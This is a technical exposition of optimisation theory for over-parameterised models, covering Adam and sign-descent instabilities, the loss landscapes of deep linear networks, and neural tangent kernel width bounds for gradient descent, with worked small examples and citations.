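For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient entries and a running average v of their squares. It moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), with corrections early in training. The constants β₁ and β₂, between 0 and 1, set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Without momentum (β₁ = 0), the method is essentially RMSProp. If β₂ and ε are also zero, it is sign descent, which moves every weight by η unless its gradient is zero.

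Sign descent usually cannot converge, because its steps never shrink. In case A with both labels equal to 1 and η = 0.2, the weights go from zero to (0.4,0.4,0.4) in two steps and then alternate forever between that point and (0.6,0.6,0.6), with the loss staying at 0.04.

Adam's averages cause a different instability. Near a solution, the gradients shrink and so does v, which makes the effective step size η/√v grow. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on the loss ½θ², where θ is a single weight, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The loss fell steadily and then jumped, even with η far below the limit of 2 for gradient descent. The jump came when the effective step size reached about 38, the stability limit 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) for curvature 1. The large gradients during a spike raise v again, and the cycle can repeat.

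This one-dimensional result applies to over-parameterised regression. In case A with both labels equal to 1 and ε = 0, Adam moves all three weights together from zero, and the common residual follows Adam on ½θ² with step size 2η. Adam can therefore converge only by landing exactly on the solution. If the residual tended to zero without reaching it, v would also tend to zero, and the effective step size would exceed the stability limit.

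Changing β₁ and β₂ alters Adam's behaviour but doesn't guarantee convergence. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, mapped the settings that produce repeated spikes on this loss. The boundary is roughly 1 − β₂ = 15.6(1 − β₁)^3.07, so with β₁ = 0.9, spikes occur mainly when β₂ is above about 0.987, which includes the usual default of 0.999. When β₂ is below the boundary, Adam can oscillate without spikes. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) constructs four-step cycles for ε = 0, β₁ at least √2 − 1 and β₂ at most β₁². These cycles exist for every step size, given suitable starting values, and never cross the stability limit.

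A positive ε makes convergence possible, because it stops the effective step size from exceeding η/ε. Close to an exact fit, Adam is then gradient descent with momentum and step size η/ε, which is stable if

η < 2ε(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)λmax)

In case A, λmax is 3. With β₁ = 0.9 and the common default ε = 10⁻⁸, the limit on η is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so a typical setting of 0.001 is almost 8,000 times the limit. Above the limit, the weights may still stay near the minimum. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) proves that RMSProp's weights eventually enter a region around the minimiser whose size is proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is never true when d exceeds n.

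*Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable β₁ and β₂, Adam converges linearly near the minimum of losses that are flatter there than a quadratic, such as θ⁴, even with ε = 0. Gradient descent is much slower on these losses. With other settings, Adam still spikes or oscillates. The theorem does not cover squared loss with a linear model, which is exactly quadratic.

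### Sampling noise in sign-based methods and Adam

SGD converges on consistent data because its steps shrink with the errors. SignSGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink in this way. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) compares the two methods on a stream of fresh examples. The noise SGD adds at each step is proportional to the current loss, but signSGD's noise is not. With a fixed step size, signSGD therefore has an error floor that further training doesn't lower. Reducing the step size late in training lowers this floor, and the other parts of signSGD's error fall faster than SGD's.

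On inconsistent data, sign-based methods can also converge towards a point that does not minimise the loss. Take three examples whose only feature is 1, with labels 0, 0 and 3. The squared loss is lowest at the mean, 1. When the weight is between 0 and 3, SignSGD with single examples decreases it on two of the three examples, so the weight drifts to the median, 0. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (Dereich and Jentzen, 2024) proves that Adam has a similar bias in a large class of stochastic problems. Adam typically converges to points where its average step is zero, and these are usually not minimisers of the loss. The error bound in *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) shrinks as the step size falls, the batch size grows and β₂ approaches 1.

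This bias comes from gradients of individual examples that cancel without each being zero. At an exact fit they are all zero, so with a positive ε Adam stays there once its averages have decayed to zero. But an exact fit can still be unstable. The bound in *Adam symmetry theorem* also assumes a unique minimiser, so it doesn't determine which of many exact fits Adam would reach.

More is known about which solution Adam reaches in classification with the logistic loss, where the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that this direction can depend on the batch size. On one structured family of datasets, full-batch Adam maximises the margin (the gap between the classes) relative to the largest absolute weight, while Adam using one example at a time maximises it relative to the Euclidean length of the weight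 vector, as gradient descent does.

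## What changes when the linear model is written as a product of matrices?

A deep linear network multiplies the features by several weight matrices. With N layers, its output for a feature vector x is W_N⋯W₂W₁x. The entries of each intermediate vector are called hidden units, and the number of them is the layer's width. The product of the matrices is a matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions. But the loss is no longer convex in the weights, and gradient descent can stop at a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Convergence theorems for these networks therefore need conditions on the starting weights.

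### The smallest case

Take one example with feature 1 and label 1, and two layers with a single weight each. The prediction is uv and the loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)²

The loss ½(uv − 1)² is not convex, because it is zero at the exact fits (1,1) and (−1,−1) but ½ at the origin, halfway between them. Its gradient, (uv − 1)(v, u), is zero at every exact fit and also at the origin. Near the origin the loss is about ½ − uv, which falls in the direction (1,1) and rises in the direction (1,−1), so the origin is a saddle.

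Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps:

du/dt = (1 − uv)v, dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

Both u² and v² change at the rate 2uv(1 − uv), so their difference c = u² − v² stays constant. The loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which equals −2(u² + v²)L. For linear regression, the PL inequality bounds the corresponding factor below by a fixed constant. Here the factor u² + v² depends on the weights and vanishes at the origin. It is never below |u² − v²| = |c|, though, so

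L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2|c|t)

If the two weights start with different absolute values, gradient flow converges to an exact fit. If c = 0, the weights start with either u = v or u = −v. From u = v, they converge to (1,1) or (−1,−1), unless they start at the origin. From u = −v, the equations become du/dt = −(1 + u²)u and dv/dt = −(1 + v²)v, so both weights shrink to zero. The prediction starts negative and would have to pass through zero to reach 1, but it is zero only when both weights are zero, where the gradient is also zero.

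| Start (u, v) | c | Initial loss | Guaranteed decay rate 2\|c\| | End point | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | (2.06, 0.49) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | (1.27, 0.79) | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, −0.99) | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.04 | (1.005, 0.995) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The bound is nearly exact for the first starting point but very loose near the line u = −v. From (1, −0.99), it guarantees a loss of 0.125 only after about 69 units of time, while the flow reaches that loss in about 5. The delay near the saddle grows like log(1/|c|) rather than 1/|c|.

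Gradient descent with a finite step size η multiplies c by 1 − η²(uv − 1)² at each step, so it conserves c only approximately. If it starts on the line u = −v, it stays exactly on that line.

### Local minima, saddles and the rank of the weights

In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved, under certain conditions, that a linear network with one hidden layer has no local minima other than global ones, and conjectured the same for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for squared loss with any depth and any widths. Let Y be the n × k matrix of labels for k outputs. The theorem assumes that

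- XᵀX is invertible and XᵀY has full rank
- there are no more outputs than features (k ≤ d)
- the matrix YᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY has k distinct eigenvalues.

Then every local minimum is global, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle.

Saddles can still trap or delay training, and depth makes them flatter. Kawaguchi shows that with one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no such direction. For the three-weight loss ½(uvw − 1)², all second derivatives are zero at the origin, and the loss nearby is about ½ − uvw. If all weights start at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 98 units of time to bring them to 0.5, compared with 4 for the two-weight loss.

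Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*, give a test that distinguishes global minima from saddles. They assume that XᵀX is invertible, that XᵀY has full rank, that n is at least d and at least k, and that the singular values of the least-squares predictions are distinct. If no hidden layer is narrower than the smaller of d and k, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum if the product W_N⋯W₁ has full rank and a saddle otherwise. In the two-weight example, the product has rank 1 at the exact fits and rank 0 at the origin.

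Half of the proof is short. When k ≤ d, the gradient with respect to W₁ is the gradient of ordinary linear regression multiplied by the transpose of W_N⋯W₂. If that product has rank k, multiplying by its transpose cannot turn a nonzero matrix into zero, so the network's gradient is zero only if the linear regression gradient is also zero. All stationary points of linear regression are global minima. When d < k, the same argument works with W_N in place of W₁.

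The other half requires XᵀY to have full rank. If the label in the two-weight example were 0, the loss would be ½(uv)² and the origin would be a global minimum with a product of rank 0. Yun and colleagues also treat networks with a narrower hidden layer. The product must then have the highest rank that the layer's width allows, and the layers after it must keep the output directions in which the least-squares predictions are largest.

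This test applies only where the gradient is zero. Almost any random set of weights in a wide enough network has a full-rank product, whatever the loss.

### The data condition is the opposite one

The matrix XᵀX is the feature covariance, up to scaling and centring. It is invertible when X has full *column* rank, which requires n ≥ d, whereas full row rank requires d ≥ n. The global minimum in these theorems is the least-squares loss, which is usually above zero when n exceeds d.

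This difference is easy to miss in the terminology, because many papers on deep linear networks store examples as columns. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, assume that X has "full row rank", but their rows are features, so this is full column rank in our notation. They also call the network overparametrized because it uses several matrices where one would suffice, although their regression problem has at least as many examples as features.

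None of cases A, B and C meets this condition, but we can often remove it by changing coordinates. If X has rank r, we can rotate the features so that the last d − r of them are zero on every training example. The corresponding columns of W₁ then have zero gradient and keep their initial values. The other weights train exactly as they would in a network with r features, whose covariance is invertible. A theorem that assumes an invertible covariance therefore also applies to training on lower-rank data, as long as its other conditions hold for the reduced problem. As in linear regression, the frozen weights still affect predictions on new inputs.

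Writing the linear model as a product can create a stationary point with nonzero loss, even when the data are consistent and X has full row rank. In Case A, a network with one hidden unit, incoming weights u and outgoing weight v predicts v(u·x). At u = (1,1,−1) and v = 0, the gradient is zero but the loss is 2.5. The gradient for u is zero because v is zero, and the gradient for v is zero because u is perpendicular to Xᵀy = (1,2,3). Linear regression on the same data has no stationary point with nonzero loss.

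### Gradient descent from almost every start

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network reaches a global minimum from every starting point in a given bounded set, except for a subset of zero volume. They assume an invertible feature covariance and place no condition on the widths. The step size must stay below a limit that depends on the bounded set. It can be constant or shrink to zero no faster than a multiple of 1/t, where t counts the steps.

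The proof first shows that the weights converge to some point with zero gradient. The main difficulty is to keep them bounded. If we multiply one layer by 1,000 and divide the next by 1,000, the product and the loss stay the same, so a small loss alone does not limit the size of each layer. Gradient flow prevents this kind of drift because it conserves the matrices

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

which generalise c. Weights for which they are all zero are *balanced*. Gradient descent changes these matrices slightly at each step, and the limit on the step size keeps the total change bounded.

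That step-size limit can be conservative. For the two-weight loss started at (0.1, 0.1), the formula with the paper's suggested constants gives a maximum step size of about 0.037, while gradient descent is stable near (1,1) for any step size below 1. The limit does not shrink exponentially with depth.

The second part of the proof uses a general result that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point. With three or more layers, some saddles may not be strict, so the theorem guarantees only that the product of the matrices converges to the best matrix of some unspecified rank. If that rank is lower than the network and data allow, training has stopped at a saddle. Nguegnang and colleagues conjecture that this almost never happens. The conjecture holds for the three-weight loss, because only starting points with u² = v² = w² can lead to the origin.

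The excluded starting points can matter in practice even when they have zero volume, because small random weights are nearly balanced. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies four square layers whose product must match a target matrix. It assumes small Gaussian starting weights, a small enough step size, a strong penalty on imbalance, and a target whose singular values are all equal. Under these conditions, gradient descent reaches the global minimum with high probability if the weights are complex, but the guarantee for real weights holds with probability only about ½.

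The missing half corresponds to u = −v. From an exactly balanced start, gradient flow never changes the rank of the product, so the determinant cannot pass through zero. The flow therefore cannot reach a target whose determinant has the opposite sign from the starting product's. Complex matrices avoid this obstruction because their determinants can go around zero. This failure doesn't contradict the conjecture about almost every start, because exactly balanced starts have zero volume.

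Small initial weights also make training slow. According to Wendin and Altafini, a network started near the origin typically learns the target's singular values one at a time, largest first, with a plateau before each. If u = v and the label is s instead of 1, the weights near the origin grow at rate s, so a singular value of 1 takes about three times as long to emerge as a singular value of 3. With larger initial weights, the network learns all the singular values together and faster.

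### Unequal layers guarantee a rate

*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, October 2026) extends the bound exp(−2|c|t) to two-layer networks of any width. The extended bound replaces |c| with a number g, the *support gap*, computed from the starting weights.

With one feature and one output, hidden unit i has an incoming weight uᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ. The prediction for feature 1 is the average of uᵢvᵢ over the units. If p, q and r are the averages of uᵢ², vᵢ² and uᵢvᵢ, then

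g = √((p − q)² + 4(pq − r²))

With one unit, pq = r² and g = |u² − v²| = |c|. With more units, a zero gap is much rarer because it requires vᵢ = uᵢ for every unit or vᵢ = −uᵢ for every unit. For example, a unit with weights (1,−1) ends at the saddle if we train it alone. Adding a unit with weights (1,1) gives p = q = 1 and r = 0. Then g = 2, and the pair reaches the global minimum even though each unit is balanced.

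For several features and outputs, we put each unit's incoming and outgoing weights in one vector, and let Σ be the average over units of each vector's outer product with itself. Let a₊ be the largest number we can subtract from each of Σ's diagonal entries for incoming weights, and add to each of those for outgoing weights, without giving Σ a negative eigenvalue. We define a₋ the same way with the two groups exchanged. The support gap is g = a₊ + a₋.

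Gradient flow conserves both numbers, so the eigenvalues of the incoming block of Σ never fall below a₊, and those of the outgoing block never fall below a₋. These blocks multiply the linear model's gradient and control how fast the product moves. If κ is the PL constant of the loss as a function of the product, the excess loss after time t is at most its initial value times exp(−2κgt).

Squared loss has a positive PL constant for any nonzero X, so the theorem covers all three cases, including case C, where the loss converges to 1. In case A with one hidden unit, starting from u = (0,0,0), v = 1 gives g = 1 and κ = 1, and the loss is at most 2.5 exp(−2t). The stuck point from the previous example, with v = 0, has g = 0.

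A positive gap requires at least min(d, k) hidden units. If the starting weights in both layers are independent Gaussians, a width proportional to d + k is enough with high probability. If one layer starts at zero and the other is random, a width proportional to min(d, k) can be enough.

Zhang and Peyré also prove that gradient descent converges linearly if the step size is below a limit that depends on the starting weights, the initial loss and the curvature of the loss. For the two-weight loss started at (2, 0), this limit is about 0.0011, roughly 390 times smaller than the stability limit near the end point, so it is little help in choosing a step size.

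### Linear residual networks

A residual network adds each layer's output to its input, so a linear residual layer multiplies by I + W instead of W. If all the W start at zero, every layer begins as the identity. Bartlett and colleagues had shown that training from this start fails for some targets. Suppose two layers multiply by single numbers u and v, and the label is −1. The network starts at u = v = 1, and training on the loss ½(uv + 1)² then drives both to zero. This is the failure from u = −v with the signs reversed.

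Zou, Long and Gu (2020), in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, avoid it by adding an input matrix A and an output matrix B that stay fixed during training. The network computes

B(I + W_L)⋯(I + W₁)Ax

and gradient descent converges linearly to the least-squares loss if

σmin(A)² σmin(B)² / (‖A‖‖B‖) ≥ C‖X‖√(L₀ − L*) / σᵣ(X)²

Here σmin is the smallest singular value, the norms are largest singular values, σᵣ(X) is the smallest *nonzero* singular value of X, L₀ is the initial loss and C is a constant. X can have any nonzero rank r. The condition requires A and B to be large relative to the initial error. The hidden layers can then fit the data while staying close to the identity, where the product cannot lose rank.

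If the labels are not much larger than the features, Gaussian A and B meet the condition with high probability when the width is at least of order krκ² log n and at least of order d + k, where κ is the condition number of the data. This width does not depend on the depth. A simpler construction needs a width of only d + k. The input matrix copies the features into d hidden units, and the output matrix multiplies k other units by a large number. The initial prediction is then zero, so increasing that number doesn't increase the initial loss.

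In an experiment with 1,000 examples of 10 features, Zou and colleagues set the labels to the negatives of the features plus a little noise. With ten hidden layers, gradient descent got stuck when A and B copied the first coordinates, even at width 200. It converged when A and B were random or followed the construction above.

Zhang and Peyré also prove linear convergence for residual networks in which every block is a trainable two-layer network, but they assume without proof that the blocks' weight products stay bounded during training.

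### Stochastic gradient descent

The convergence rate of SGD again depends on the labels. Zou and colleagues prove that SGD on their residual network converges linearly when the minimum loss is zero, meaning the network can fit the labels exactly. Otherwise, their step size must shrink with the target error, and the number of steps grows roughly in inverse proportion to that error. Both results require wider networks than the gradient descent result does.

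In *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, Lugosi and Nualart (2024) replace SGD's steps with a continuous random process. For a deep linear network with one output, they prove convergence to an exact fit with probability close to 1. They start the first layer at zero, give the other layers positive weights and make the last layer's weights large, which is an extreme form of imbalance.

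*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, October 2026) proves a result for SGD from any starting point, but with a much weaker conclusion.

| Result | Data | Width | Start | Step size | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguegnang and colleagues, 2021 | XᵀX invertible | any | almost any | below a limit; constant or slowly shrinking | global minimum for two layers |
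| Zhang and Peyré, two layers | any | at least the smaller of d and k | positive support gap | infinitesimal, or below a limit | global minimum, linear rate |
| Zou and colleagues, gradient descent | any nonzero X | d + k with suitable A and B | hidden weights zero | below a limit | global minimum, linear rate |
| Lugosi and Nualart | bounded, consistent, invertible covariance | any | first layer zero, last layer large | continuous time, low noise | exact fit, probability near 1 |
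| Nguegnang and colleagues, 2026 | any | any | any | shrinking | gradient tends to zero |

The 2026 SGD theorem applies to the loss plus a penalty, λ(½‖W‖²)^β, where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights and β is at least the number of layers. The penalty keeps the weights bounded for any λ > 0 if β exceeds the number of layers, and for large enough λ if the two are equal. The step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. With probability 1, the penalised loss then converges, its gradient tends to zero, and the weights approach the set of points where that gradient is zero.

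That set includes saddles. In the two-weight example, the origin still has zero gradient after we add the penalty, so a run that ends there satisfies the theorem. The penalty also moves the global minimum away from the exact fits. With β = 3 and λ = 0.01, the best prediction is about 0.97 instead of 1. Nguegnang and colleagues describe the problem without the penalty as open, because they could not show that SGD's weights stay bounded.

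## How does the condition carry over to neural networks, and how wide must they be?

For a neural network, the full-row-rank condition applies to the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of all training predictions with respect to all parameters. Unlike X, the Jacobian changes during training, so full row rank at the start does not guarantee convergence. But if it stays far enough from losing rank throughout a certain ball around the starting parameters, gradient descent reaches zero loss without leaving that ball. A wide enough network meets this condition. The widths in published theorems range from more neurons than any computer could hold down to roughly the square root of the number of examples, and the smallest widths require a very unusual starting point.

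### The Jacobian takes the place of the feature matrix

Let f(θ) be the list of n training predictions of a model with p parameters θ, and let r = f(θ) − y. Row i of the Jacobian J(θ) lists the slopes of prediction i with respect to each parameter, so J has n rows and p columns. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr. Under gradient flow the parameters follow dθ/dt = −Jᵀr, and the chain rule gives

dr/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀr = −K(θ)r

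The matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j measures how strongly a step on example j alone changes the prediction for example i. For a linear model, J is X and K is XXᵀ, which gives the residual formula for linear regression with infinitesimal steps. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, also derives these dynamics for other losses and points out that squared loss gives a linear equation with an exact solution if K stays constant.

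J has full row rank exactly when K has no zero eigenvalue. This requires at least as many parameters as equations, and a model with k outputs has nk equations rather than n.

The two-weight model from the previous section, with prediction uv and label 1, has J = (v, u) and K = u² + v². At (1,−1) the kernel is 2, so J has full row rank. Yet gradient flow from that point converges to the origin, where K is zero and the loss is ½. A convergence proof therefore has to control the kernel along the whole path.

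### Why the parameters never leave a ball

Suppose that the smallest singular value of J(θ) is at least α > 0 at every θ within distance |r(0)|/α of the starting parameters, where |r(0)| is the length of the initial residual. Then gradient flow on a smooth model stays in that ball, and

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2α²t)

The proof compares how fast the error falls with how fast the parameters move. Let s be the length of the path travelled so far. The parameters move at speed ds/dt = |Jᵀr|, and the length of the residual changes at the rate

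d|r|/dt = −rᵀJJᵀr/|r| = −|Jᵀr|²/|r|

Inside the ball, |Jᵀr| is at least α|r|. Using this bound for one of the two factors |Jᵀr| gives

d|r|/dt ≤ −α|Jᵀr| = −α ds/dt

so the quantity αs + |r| never increases. It starts at |r(0)|, and therefore

αs(t) + |r(t)| ≤ |r(0)|

The parameters must travel at least |r(0)|/α to reach the edge of the ball. By then αs has reached |r(0)|, so the residual must be zero. The gradient is then also zero, and the parameters stop. They can't leave the ball, so the bound on J holds for the entire run.

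Applying the bound to both factors gives d|r|/dt ≤ −α²|r|, so |r| decays at least as fast as exp(−α²t). The loss is proportional to |r|², so it decays at least as fast as exp(−2α²t). Since the parameters follow a path of finite length, they converge to an exact fit.

The argument proves that the ball contains an exact fit, rather than assuming it. For a linear model J is constant, so the condition reduces to full row rank. For a nonlinear model the labels matter too, because they help determine |r(0)| and therefore the size of the ball.

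In the two-weight model, the smallest singular value of J is the distance from (u, v) to the origin. If we start at (2,0), the initial residual has length 1, and every point within distance 1 of the start is at least 1 from the origin, so the condition holds with α = 1. Gradient flow ends at (2.06, 0.49), about 0.49 from the start. A start at (1,0) fails the condition for every α, although gradient flow still converges from there. At (10,0) the condition holds with α ≈ 9.9, and the ball has a radius of only 0.1. All three starts predict zero, but the model is more sensitive to its weights when it starts further from the origin, so a smaller movement fits the label and the kernel changes less.

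Exact duplicates break the rank condition here too, because they have identical rows in J. If their labels agree, as in case B, we can merge them into one example with double weight and apply the argument to the merged data.

### Gradient descent and SGD

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a version of this result for gradient descent with finite steps. Their theorem assumes that

- all singular values of J lie between α and β in a ball of radius 4|r(0)|/α
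- J differs by at most α²/(2β) between any two points of the ball.

With a step size η of at most 1/(2β²), each step then multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηα²/2. The proof for gradient flow has no counterpart to the second assumption, which is used here because a finite step relies on the Jacobian at the point where the step begins. If J changes smoothly, a smaller step size can replace this assumption and also allow the radius to shrink back to |r(0)|/α.

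The required radius is within a factor of β/α of the smallest possible. Inside the ball, moving the parameters by a distance D changes the predictions by at most βD, so every exact fit is at least |r(0)|/β from the start. Gradient descent therefore ends at most β/α times as far from the start as the nearest exact fit, and in linear regression it ends at the nearest one.

SGD needs more, because a single step can increase the residual and move away from the solution. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi enlarge the ball to radius ν|r(0)|/α with ν at least 3, require a bound B on the length of each row of J, and limit the step size to α²/(νβ²B²) or less. The run then stays in the ball with probability at least

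1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p)

For a model with many parameters, the last factor is close to 1, so a 99% guarantee requires ν to be about 400. The ball must then be about 400 times as wide as the one for gradient flow, and the steps proportionally smaller. On runs that stay inside the ball, the expected squared residual shrinks linearly with a fixed step size. Consistency needs no separate assumption, because the condition on J implies an exact fit.

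### The PL* condition

The bound on J is a local form of the PL inequality. The calculation for linear regression, with K in place of XXᵀ, gives

½|∇L|² ≥ λmin(K) L

In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin define the PL* condition on a set of parameters as |∇L|² ≥ μL throughout that set. The ordinary PL inequality has the loss's excess over its minimum in place of L, but PL* uses the loss itself, so every stationary point in the set must have zero loss. They prove that if PL* holds in a ball of radius of order 1/μ, the ball contains an exact fit and gradient descent from its centre converges to one exponentially fast. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi have a similar theorem for smooth losses with a radius proportional to √(L(0)/μ), which is a weaker requirement when μ is small.

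Liu and colleagues prefer PL* to convexity because the loss of an over-parameterised nonlinear model is usually not convex, even close to a solution. For example, the exact fits of the two-weight model form the curve uv = 1. A straight line between two nearby points on the same branch leaves the curve, so the loss is zero at both ends and positive in between, which is impossible for a convex function. PL* can still hold there because it depends on the first derivatives of the predictions, not on the curvature of the loss. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) uses the same link between the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and the gradient to study local convergence in networks of finite width.

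A model with fewer parameters than equations can't satisfy PL* anywhere, because its kernel always has a zero eigenvalue. Even very large models may have too few parameters when trained on very large datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest requiring PL* only where the loss is above some threshold, which is enough to prove that gradient descent reduces the loss to about that threshold. They conjecture that many large systems behave this way until training stops, but don't prove it for any particular network.

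### Linearly independent inputs need no width

If the inputs themselves are linearly independent, the original condition on X carries over almost unchanged. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x)

where training changes only the incoming weights wⱼ, and the fixed output weights vⱼ have squares that add up to 1. The activation function φ is smooth and its slope is always between γ > 0 and some upper limit. Let Dⱼ be the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) of neuron j on the n examples. The tangent kernel is

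K = Σ vⱼ²DⱼXXᵀDⱼ

Each Dⱼ multiplies the length of any vector by at least γ, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least γ²λmin(XXᵀ) for every choice of weights. The weights therefore need not stay in a ball, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges linearly to an exact fit from any start, even if the network has a single neuron.

The theorem requires n ≤ d, which excludes most datasets. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 colour values each. The theorem also excludes the standard ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(z, 0), whose slope is zero for negative z. When n > d, the extra independence has to come from the nonlinearity, and proofs obtain it by assuming the network is wide.

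### How width keeps the kernel steady

Increasing the width brings the kernel at random initialisation closer to a fixed matrix, which is nonsingular under suitable conditions on the data. It also reduces how much the kernel changes before the network fits the data.

A wide version of the two-weight model has m neurons with incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, and it predicts Σuᵢvᵢ/√m. The kernel is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over the neurons. If the starting weights are independent standard Gaussians, this average is close to 2 when m is large. Moving the weights by a total distance D changes the Jacobian by D/√m, which becomes negligible as m grows.

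If the kernel at initialisation is exactly 2 and the initial residual has length 1, the ball argument works only with at least 4 neurons. The table uses the largest α that works.

| Neurons | Length of the starting weight vector | Radius of the ball | Kernel is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 0.71 | 1.98 |

With 10,000 neurons, the weights move by at most 0.5% of their initial length, and the kernel loses at most 1% of its value. The network can still change its prediction by 1 because the neurons' small changes add up.

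Real networks behave similarly if their output layer is linear. Liu and colleagues bound the second derivatives of the predictions near a random start by a quantity of order 1/√m. This bound also limits how far the kernel's smallest eigenvalue can move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK), stays constant throughout training. Golikov notes that the kernels of realistic finite networks change during training.

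### A two-layer ReLU network, step by step

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, carry out this programme for

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ max(wⱼ·x, 0)

The incoming weights start as standard Gaussians, and the output weights aⱼ are random signs that stay fixed. The inputs have length 1 and the labels are bounded.

A neuron is active on an input x if wⱼ·x ≥ 0. As the width m grows, the kernel at the start of training approaches a limiting matrix H, whose entry for examples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the probability that a random neuron is active on both. If the angle between the two inputs is φ, that probability is ½ − φ/(2π). Du and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue of H, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

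This assumption is much weaker than full row rank. For example, the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2 don't have full row rank, because the third is a weighted sum of the other two, but λ₀ is still 1/8. Some condition on parallel inputs is necessary because the network has no bias terms. Its prediction for (2,0) is always twice its prediction for (1,0), as in a linear model.

If the width m is at least of order (n²/λ₀²)log(n/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel at initialisation is at least ¾λ₀.

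**How far the neurons can move safely.** A neuron's slope on an input changes only when the neuron switches between active and inactive. If it has moved by at most R, it can have switched on xᵢ only if wⱼ·xᵢ was within R of zero at the start. For a Gaussian weight vector this has probability below R. Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries of the kernel shows that its smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀ if no neuron moves further than

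R = cδλ₀/n²

for a small constant c.

**How far the neurons do move.** As long as the eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀, the squared residual falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t). Neuron j moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)|r|, and integrating over time limits its total movement to

2√n|r(0)|/(√m λ₀)

(The paper omits the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the order of the result.)

**Closing the loop.** If this distance is less than R, no neuron can ever reach the limit, because the eigenvalue bound holds right up to the moment when it would. That requires m to be at least of order n⁵|r(0)|²/(λ₀⁴δ²). With random starting weights |r(0)|² is of order n/δ, so the final requirement is

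m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

About n² neurons are enough to keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue bounded away from zero at initialisation. The required width rises to order n⁶ because the bound must also hold throughout training. Du and colleagues prove the same order of width for gradient descent with a step size of order λ₀/n². Training both layers under gradient flow adds a logarithmic factor to the width.

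They tested the mechanism on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Over 100 steps, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller. These trends agree with the proof, although the n⁶ in its width requirement is 10¹⁸ here, far beyond any trainable width. The case is also fairly easy, since the inputs are linearly independent with probability one.

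The required width also depends on the data through the λ₀ in the denominator. For two inputs separated by a small angle φ, λ₀ is at most about φ/(2π). The near-duplicates (1,0,1) and (1,0,1.001), scaled to length 1, give λ₀ of at most 0.00008 and multiply the width by about 10¹⁶. Adding examples usually shrinks the smallest angle between any two of them. With n random inputs on a sphere in three dimensions, that angle is typically of order 1/n, which raises the requirement from n⁶ to at least n¹⁰. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, point out more generally that the kernel's eigenvalues tend to zero as the number of examples grows. They avoid λ₀ by bounding the expected error on new data for averaged SGD over a stream of fresh examples, but the width they need depends on the number of steps and the desired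 accuracy.

### Deep networks

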